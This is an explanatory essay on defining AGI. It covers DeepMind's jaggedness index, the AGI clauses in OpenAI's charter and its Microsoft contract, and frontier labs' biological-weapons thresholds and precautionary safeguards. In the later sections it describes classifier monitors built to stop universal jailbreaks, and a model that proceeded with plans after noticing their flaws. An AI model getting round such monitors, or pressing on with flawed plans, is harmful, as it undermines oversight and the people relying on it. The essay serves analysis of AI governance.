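The DeepMind work on jaggedness builds on Levels of AGI, a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and others at the company published in 2023 after analyzing nine earlier definitions and case studies. They rated systems by their abilities, not by how the systems work or whether they are conscious. A system doesn't have to be in use to qualify, because legal or safety concerns might keep a capable one off the market. *Defining AI Agents* describes these principles.

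The scale has two dimensions, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. As the table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows, the levels run from 0, for no AI, to 5, for a system that outperforms everyone:

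| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | – |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all people |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. The chess computer Deep Blue was a narrow virtuoso, and no system had reached the general version of that level when the table appeared. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed their five steps of generality because they objected to having only two categories. A system that has mastered most but not all office work fits neither category well.

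Morris and colleagues now treat a system's AGI level as a floor of general ability, with spikes above it where the system is much stronger. A system with a floor at the competent level might have a superhuman spike in coding. They expect such spikes to matter early, and say that very uneven systems could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. But they expect that a system needs some minimum of memory and planning to have a large effect, however good it is at mathematics.

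The paper defines the spread of a profile precisely, but gives no formula for the floor. If the floor is the lowest score, it depends heavily on which skills are listed. The paper suggests listing mental abilities, practical skills, or the tasks people actually use AI for. A theory of mental abilities might list 10 or 20, while a European classification of occupational skills lists about 14,000, and even a very capable system will probably be bad at at least one of those. A short list avoids this problem but may omit a dangerous skill.

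### The jaggedness index

To compare scores from different tests, Morris and colleagues convert each one to a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. A standard deviation measures how widely people's own scores vary. The z-score is then clipped, so that no value can go beyond a limit *C* in either direction:

z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ))

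Here *x* is the model's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the human scores. The paper uses *C* = 3 as an example. Clipping is meant to stop one enormous strength from dominating the result.

The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of a model's clipped z-scores over *N* tasks:

J = √[((z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²)/N]

Here *m* is the mean of the z-scores. *J* is 0 for a perfectly smooth profile, whether the system is uniformly poor or uniformly superhuman.

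The worked example uses the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question contest for strong high-school students, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
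| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the distance is about 3.01, so *J* is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is about 1.82, so *J* is 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is 39% less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

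The result depends on whom the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline is contest participants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle baseline is ordinary people. An average adult would solve very few of the contest problems, so if the mathematics baseline were also ordinary people, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. *J* would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

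A different set of tasks can suggest the opposite trend. The standard deviation of the ten scores in *A Definition of AGI*, each as a percentage of full marks, is about 27 percentage points for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-5. By that measure, OpenAI's models became slightly more uneven between 2023 and 2025. These figures can't be compared directly with *J* because the scores are not z-scores, but they show that two tasks are too few to establish a general trend.

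### Why J would make a poor trigger

Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in *J* between generations of models could be an early sign of safety problems, but they don't propose a value of *J* at which anyone should act. Based on this suggestion, a regulator or company might order a review whenever *J* rises sharply.

Clipping could prevent that review when it was most needed. Suppose a model has a z-score of 3 in cyberattacks and 0 in four other skills, so *J* is 1.2. Its successor scores 10 in cyberattacks and 1 in the other four. With a limit of 3, the formula still counts the cyberattack score as 3, so *J* falls to 0.8, which indicates a more even profile although the cyberattack score is now much further ahead of the others. Without clipping, *J* would have risen to 3.6.

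Raising the limit would help only if the tests could measure such high ability. A perfect score of 15 in the mathematics contest has a z-score of (15 − 6.24)/3.5, or 2.50, so no model can reach the limit of 3 on it. Gemini 3 Pro already had a z-score of 2.29, so a later model could gain at most 0.21, even if it solved research-level problems. A perfect score on the visual puzzles has a z-score of 1.57, so *J* would be 0.47 for any model with full marks on both tests, however capable it was.

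*J* also doesn't identify which skills stand out. Swapping a model's scores for hacking and cooking would leave *J* unchanged, although the original and swapped versions would need very different safeguards. The profile used to calculate the index includes each skill's score, and a trigger could use the relevant score directly, as developers' capability thresholds do.

### Untested claims about risk

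Morris and colleagues expect a rising floor to be an early sign of new spikes. They argue that attacks that could cause a catastrophe rarely depend on one narrow skill, because they require a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of a field. A system that is better at everything has more of the skills from which a dangerous ability could develop, and is more likely to be able to carry out a complex plan. If they are right, a rising floor could give governments time to prepare before a system crosses a specific threshold.

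Nobody has tested this claim, and the paper leaves measuring the jaggedness of specific models to future research. A test would need scores from many generations of models on the same tasks, to see whether a rise in the floor usually comes before a new spike. The ten-domain scores allow a crude check. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 and reasoning from 0 to 7, while the lowest score stayed at zero because neither model could store long-term memories. If the floor is the lowest score, it did not rise before either improvement. An average would have risen, but partly because it includes the mathematics and reasoning gains it was supposed to predict.

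According to the paper itself, people who track only the floor could be surprised by a spike, so the floor is at best one warning sign among several. A rise in the floor might justify more frequent testing for dangerous skills, but a floor that stayed low would not justify postponing those tests.

The researchers also suggest that a very jagged system may be less able to act alone. It might lack the breadth to carry out a plan that spans several fields, and so depend on people for the rest. They think the risk of losing control of such a system is arguably lower than for a smooth one. But they describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system with superhuman skill in one area lacks the common sense to use it safely. It might cause an accident by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

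These effects work in opposite directions, and the paper calls for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real risks. Mollick's trials with Fable are consistent with dependence on people, since he had to notice for himself when the work had become repetitive or dull. But the trials involved harmless projects and a user who wanted good results, so they provide little evidence about a system pursuing a harmful goal.

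Even if gaps make a system less able to act alone, they offer much less protection against misuse. A criminal who plans well but can't write malicious code would benefit from a system that writes such code well but plans poorly. The criminal could do the planning, so the system's lowest score would not limit what the criminal could do with it.

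## AGI as a trigger in OpenAI's charter and its Microsoft contract

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a rival that came close to AGI first, and its 2019 agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. Both relied on a one-sentence definition of AGI with no scores or tests, and neither provision was ever triggered. In April 2026, OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles, and the two companies apparently replaced the contract's AGI condition with fixed dates.

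### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". AI could meet this definition even if it failed completely at a large minority of that work. For example, it could qualify even if robots never learned to fit pipes, a weakness that would rule it out under a definition requiring human parity on every task. The charter is stricter in another respect, because it requires AI to outperform people, not just match them.

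The meaning of "most economically valuable work" depends on how work is measured. Suppose AI outperforms people at all office work and at nothing else, and office work makes up 45% of the hours people work but 60% of their pay. AI would then outperform people at most economically valuable work if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by hours.

The value of work also changes as AI spreads. When AI does a job cheaply, the price of that work tends to fall, and people move to jobs that AI can't do. AI's share of valuable work could then shrink even if AI became no less capable. Anyone judging whether AGI has been reached could avoid this by measuring the value of work in a fixed year, but the charter doesn't name a year.

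"Outperform" could mean better work or cheaper work, and the comparison could be with typical workers or the best ones. "Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much supervision would disqualify a system.

The contract with Microsoft defines AGI almost as the charter does, but it requires "a highly autonomous system" where the charter uses the plural "systems", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Several specialized models that together cover most work might therefore satisfy the charter but not the contract.

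OpenAI has also described AGI in terms that differ from the charter's. In July 2019, the month it announced the Microsoft deal, it wrote that an AGI would master a field of study "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one human. A system could master 20 sciences at that level and still be unable to run a shop, while another could do most paid work slightly better than ordinary workers without being a world expert at anything.

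Paraphrases change the definition further. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks" that AI performs as well as a human or better. The charter's definition doesn't exclude physical work, and AI that only matches human performance doesn't meet it.

### The promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical triggering condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in ...".

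This condition has an advantage over most AGI triggers because it depends on a forecast, so it would take effect before anyone built AGI. But the charter doesn't specify who makes the forecast, and the surveys show that forecasters disagree a lot. The charter also doesn't explain how to decide whether a rival's values are acceptable.

The suggested condition could also go unmet in a close race, which is the situation the promise was meant for. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, but none has a better-than-even chance. OpenAI could also avoid the obligation by claiming to be ahead, since the promise covers only a project that comes close "before we do".

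In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed the promise and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI has apparently never declared that a rival met the condition, but at least one commentator has argued that OpenAI should yield to Anthropic. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes the argument, which cites Anthropic's safety-focused culture and its training of models on written principles. Those reasons concern Anthropic's values, but the condition also requires Anthropic to be close to AGI.

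Anthropic's own forecast would support that part of the claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI, so OpenAI could have replied that Anthropic was not ahead.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that gave AGI less emphasis. Index.vn notes that they don't mention stepping aside for a rival and that they acknowledge OpenAI's much greater influence. According to Euronews (2026), Altman had written earlier that month that AGI "makes people do crazy things" and the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody controlled it. The charter, including the promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June. OpenAI seems to have abandoned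 the promise without formally revoking it.

### A license for "pre-AGI" technology

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and build computing systems for it. OpenAI said in its own announcement that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this statement and the later ones that changed the deal.

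Accounts of the clause differ slightly. Willison says that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void once OpenAI achieved AGI, while Huxiu says that Microsoft would lose rights only to technology developed afterward. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits Huxiu's version better. In that version, Microsoft could have kept selling older models but would have had no claim to the AGI itself.

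Huxiu explains the clause as protection for OpenAI's mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit but needed more money than donors would give, so it let investors make a profit up to a limit. But AGI was supposed to benefit everyone, so no single company should own it. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

That gave OpenAI great power over its largest backer. Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Futurism, but Microsoft was so far behind in AI that it accepted the clause. The clause may also have seemed a small concession to people who thought AGI was remote. In an email shown in court in 2026 and quoted by Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called himself "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough.

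### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that the 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a very different test. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

The companies' public statements leave it unclear whether this test replaced the charter's definition. Huxiu describes it as a second trigger that the companies added in 2023. Futurism also describes two possible declarations, one of AGI and one of "sufficient AGI", and says the second depended on the ability to generate these profits.

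The reported test was based on the profit a system is able to earn, so OpenAI could have argued that a model met it before the company had made any profit. Judging that claim would have required forecasting prices, costs and competition, even though profit looks easier to measure than "most economically valuable work".

Profit is also a poor measure of generality. A system that was superhuman only at coding might earn $100 billion and pass the test, while a system that met even an all-tasks definition of AGI might earn too little to pass if competitors sold similar systems at cost.

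The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a limit on what investors could earn. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 included a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, roughly seven times its money. That is close enough to $100 billion that Microsoft's share probably made up most of the total.

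California Insider adds that the target would rise with inflation and by another 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft received it. Four increases of 20% would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion, even without inflation. If the profit test followed the investors' entitlements, each year the test would have become harder to meet, regardless of what AI could do.

### The expert panel

By 2025, OpenAI's leaders thought they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to OODA Loop's summary of the Journal's reporting. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Futurism reports that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that surpassed an advanced human programmer.

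Such an agent would clearly have been a jagged system. Coding is only one kind of valuable work, so superhuman coding alone would not satisfy the charter's definition. OpenAI might have argued that an agent able to write any software could automate most other work, but that would have been a prediction about the agent's effects. Microsoft could have sued, and the court would have had no agreed test to apply.

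OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI would have lost up to $10 billion in funding if it had not finished the restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. After a non-binding memorandum in September, the companies announced a new agreement on October 28.

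The new terms (Microsoft, 2025) reduced both OpenAI's control over deciding when AGI had been reached and the consequences of that decision. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

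The announcement doesn't name the panel's members or explain how they would test a system. They would have had to choose how to read the definition, such as whether to measure a majority of work by hours or by pay. The panel had nothing to decide until OpenAI declared AGI, so Microsoft and other outsiders could not start the process, even if they thought AGI had arrived.

The agreement's definition of research methods could have mattered more than the panel, because it includes models meant only for research or internal use. If OpenAI's first AGI had been an internal model, Microsoft could have lost access to it once the panel verified AGI, despite keeping its rights to released models through 2032. Microsoft's access would then have depended partly on OpenAI's plans for releasing the model.

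### Fixed dates

The panel lasted six months, with no public declaration of AGI to verify. OpenAI announced new investors, including Amazon, on February 27, 2026. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they didn't give the definition.

On April 27 OpenAI and Microsoft announced another revision. According to Microsoft (2026), its license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but subject to a total cap. Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

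The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from its wording about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge did too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported this reading in September when he said the term "AGI" was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

| Agreement | Condition | Who decides | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
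| 2019 | One system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Loses rights to AGI, and by some accounts to earlier technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems can generate about $100 billion in profits, as a replacement or second trigger | OpenAI | Loses the same rights |
| October 2025 | AGI, without a published definition | OpenAI declares, experts verify | Loses exclusivity, revenue share and research methods, but keeps models and products through 2032 |
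| April 2026 | Fixed dates | Nobody | Revenue share ends after 2030 and license after 2032 |

The 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The trial did not produce a ruling on the contract's definition of AGI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, and the jury sided with them, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### Who gained from an early or late declaration

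Before October 2025, declaring AGI early would have let OpenAI sell its most valuable technology without Microsoft, which would have lost rights it had invested billions to obtain. Declaring it late would have kept those rights in force while OpenAI built systems that the clause was meant to keep any single company from controlling. The two companies therefore had financial reasons to prefer different readings of the clause.

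The October terms reduced these stakes but left them large. If, hypothetically, OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, each year's delay in verifying AGI would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft. Microsoft now also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so if the payments ended, it would recover roughly $2.7 billion of each lost $10 billion through the value of its shares, before taxes, but it would still be better off with a late declaration.

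Microsoft would also have gained something from an early declaration of AGI. The October agreement allowed it to pursue AGI by itself, but limited the computing power it could use if it relied on OpenAI's technology before a declaration. If those limits ended when OpenAI declared AGI, the declaration would have helped a competitor.

Amazon's investment may have given OpenAI another reason to declare AGI early. According to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), The Information reported that $35 billion of the money could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. GeekWire found that the published filing refers to a milestone that could oblige Amazon to invest the rest within five business days, but Amazon had blacked out the milestone's description, so the connection to AGI is speculation.

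Vague wording made the Microsoft clause useful in negotiations even though OpenAI never invoked it. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI and Microsoft could threaten to sue, because the definition left equal room to argue that a strong system did or did not qualify. A more precise definition would have weakened both threats, although the companies would still have had reasons to influence the tests.

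The Decoder points out that both chief executives played down the term while their contract depended on it. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", two months before signing an agreement that used it to decide who owned what. Since April 2026, OpenAI's leaders have been able to say that AGI has arrived without affecting Microsoft's rights. Such claims now have less serious consequences for the company, so they are weaker evidence that it believes a contractual definition has been met.

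### Why a safety trigger is different

This history gives little support to the idea that replacing "every task" with "most" makes AGI a workable trigger. OpenAI's definition was looser than one requiring human parity on every task, but OpenAI and Microsoft still disagreed about whether a declaration of AGI was near. They changed the test, then who would judge it, and finally removed the condition. Nobody asked the expert panel for a verdict, so it is unknown whether experts could have applied the definition consistently.

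The removal also doesn't prove that the companies wanted to avoid admitting that AGI was close. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and Microsoft gained predictable payments. Huxiu's author declines to infer a motive from the timing, because companies have many commercial reasons to revise a contract. This is a single contract, between companies whose bargaining power changed a lot in seven years.

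Fixed dates solved the commercial problem, which was that Microsoft needed to know how long its rights would last regardless of how quickly AI progressed. A date can't replace a safety trigger, which is meant to make precautions depend on what a system can do. If a dangerous ability arrived in 2027, safeguards scheduled for 2030 would come too late.

If OpenAI had declared AGI a year too early, OpenAI would have gained much of what Microsoft lost, and a court could have ordered compensation. But if a developer recognizes a dangerous ability a year too late, the harm may fall on people who never signed the agreement, and compensation may be impossible. It can therefore make sense to demand strong proof before transferring commercial rights but to require safeguards on much weaker evidence. OpenAI has separate thresholds for dangerous abilities in particular domains, which it can apply without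 deciding whether a system is AGI.

The charter's promise was closer to a safety trigger than the Microsoft clause was, and OpenAI dropped it more easily. Changing the clause took negotiations and concessions because Microsoft had to agree to each revision. The charter gave no rival, regulator or other outsider a similar right to refuse changes.

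## Biological-weapons thresholds crossed as a precaution

The leading AI developers have safety policies, usually called safety frameworks, whose action triggers don't mention AGI. A framework names a dangerous domain such as biological weapons, sets a threshold of ability in it, and lists the safeguards a model needs at that threshold. A model may still need the safeguards if it can't do other tasks, such as running a shop or folding laundry. In *precautionary activation*, a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI each did this in 2025 with a model that they hadn't shown to have reached it.

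### Three frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, describes the policy's core idea as testing models for dangerous abilities and not releasing one the company finds too risky until safeguards are in place. The version in force that month had a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons reaches this threshold and needs the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

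The policy's rule for doubtful cases matters as much as the threshold. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required a positive argument that a model is far enough below a threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model gets the higher standard if it has not been determined to be far enough below. If the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic's rule would turn the safeguards on, while a rule that requires proof of crossing would leave them off. Under most definitions of AGI, by contrast, nobody declares the condition met while there is doubt.

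OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, rates models separately in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI first gave a model the Critical rating in September 2026, for cybersecurity.

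OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools people had in 2021, so the standard doesn't rise as AI spreads. If people already have a chatbot that gives dangerous help, an equally helpful new model still counts as High, even though it adds almost nothing to what they can do.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels" for similar domains. The company also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each level, so that it has time to prepare if a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with such weapons.

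### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic had partly decided to activate ASL-3 before it finished testing Claude Opus 4. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, but saw some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then chose to apply the protections to its next top model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and expected to have to revise its first attempt.

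The test closest to the wording of the threshold was a controlled trial, summarized in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, according to the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests. With so few people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The institute listed no comparable trial by any of six other developers.

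Other tests gave mixed results. According to passages from the system card in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, expert testers saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. But the model made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", and on short computational biology tasks it did about as well as Sonnet 3.7.

These results amount to a partial crossing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and asks whether the tests supported the company's decision. The tests supported acting under doubt much better than they would have supported a claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because a written plan shows what someone knows but not whether they could carry it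 out. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level of protection, as its policy required before release.

Anthropic designed the deployment safeguards to stop people from misusing the model through ordinary access. Their main component is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that monitor what users ask and what Claude answers, and block certain content as it appears. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Their main target was the *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that repeatedly and reliably gets past a model's protections. Anthropic considered this the greatest danger because its experts expected misuse to require prolonged help rather than the answer to one question.

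Anthropic also offered rewards for reporting jailbreaks, hired firms to look for them on public forums and black markets, and checked conversations afterward with slower but more accurate systems. Vetted organizations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

Other safeguards protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights could run Claude without any classifier. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft.

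On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard must stop. It reasoned that the threat behind CBRN-3 involves many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That argument is plausible, but the timing shows that a developer can change the security required after crossing a threshold shortly before it has to comply.

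The company said it might return to the lower standard if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. A year later it was still using the ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models, and it promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and works on its own virtual computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was the first OpenAI release treated this way.

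OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology, and a second model then assessed whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI also trained the system to refuse harmful requests and paid people to find universal jailbreaks, and it could ban accounts.

OpenAI's decision supports the idea that a threshold for one domain can trigger action without agreement about AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft were still negotiating the AGI clause in their contract at the time, but this didn't affect the biology rating. It was also easier for OpenAI to act because the rating didn't stop the release, and because users of a general assistant lose little when it refuses dangerous biology questions.

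### One threshold becomes two

As models improved, a single threshold for biological weapons became too coarse, because help with known weapons and help with new ones call for different safeguards. Anthropic had added a higher threshold in March 2025, for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Its 2026 policy instead separates known weapons from novel ones:

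- *CB-1* covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons, and deploy them, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- *CB-2* covers models that can replace the scarce experts who are currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind.

Under the policy's more detailed definition of CB-2, a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, must be able to use the model for the entire process of designing through deploying a weapon. The weapon must be able to do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Without the model, or with only the best AI of 2023, the same team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

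In June 2026 Anthropic applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos 5, the version of its most capable model that it offered only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as CB-1, although the automated tests gave mixed results. The model scored 56% on a set of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 22%. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two longer tasks, where Anthropic considered 0.80 notable. Anthropic had acted as a precaution in 2025, but it now regarded CB-1 as the default for a model this strong and would have needed compelling evidence to remove the protections.

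The company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence for a crossing came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

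If Mythos 5 made specialist knowledge unnecessary, it could do part of what CB-2 describes. But six teams is a very small sample. If the teams had been equally good and ranked at random, teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't directly show how much the model contributed.

But other evidence showed limits to Mythos 5's abilities. It combined and extended published ideas well but rarely produced a new one that the reviewers considered promising. It accepted whatever approach a user proposed, and sometimes went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them. In a trial with five teams, experts found critical gaps in all of the teams' plans for a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic had not tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knew whether they would work.

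These weaknesses resemble the ones Mollick found in Fable 5.2, whose agents improved details without checking whether the whole was any good. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace leading experts in a few areas, but its weak judgment and lack of new ideas kept it below the CB-2 threshold, which requires a model to support the entire process. A trigger for a single domain can therefore also depend on a model's weakest abilities.

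Anthropic had also revised the wording of CB-2 on May 26, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. The change could still affect a close case. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, which is closer to meeting a threshold about assisting experts than one about replacing them.

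Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It gave Fable 5, the generally available version of the same model, new classifiers that detect requests involving advanced biology research. In Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable Claude model answers the requests they flag. Vetted users could apply for access to the full biological abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security but admitted that a determined and sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model. It rated the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

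Anthropic reached the same pair of verdicts for later models, treating Claude Opus 5, released in July, as CB-1 but not CB-2, and concluding in September that Mythos 5.1 was not CB-2 either. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the CB-2 judgment depends heavily on tests that need a lot of expert labor. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model, and chance can affect the results because the groups involved are small.

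### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on whether the 2025 precautions were necessary appeared nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The tasks represent some of the practical skills that someone making a virus would need.

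AI did not help more people complete the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (about 5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (about 6.6%). One more success with AI would have made the rates almost equal. By a standard approximation, these counts are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it.

The researchers also combined results from the separate tasks to get a more precise estimate. People with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with some harm, no effect or a large benefit. This analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers devised it after the trial. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent steps, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely, and the trial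 was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

The results count against the idea that mid-2025 AI turned novices into competent laboratory workers. They also show why high scores on written tests can mislead. A novice with correct instructions may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong. Opus 4's large effect on written plans may therefore have exaggerated how much it would help someone make a weapon.

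That doesn't make the precaution premature, because Anthropic had to decide in May 2025 and the trial began in June. If it had waited for the results, it would have released several stronger models before learning them. The results still wouldn't have let it rule out a meaningful benefit, which is the standard its policy sets. CBRN-3 also covered help with obtaining and deploying a weapon, and laboratory tasks measure only part of that.

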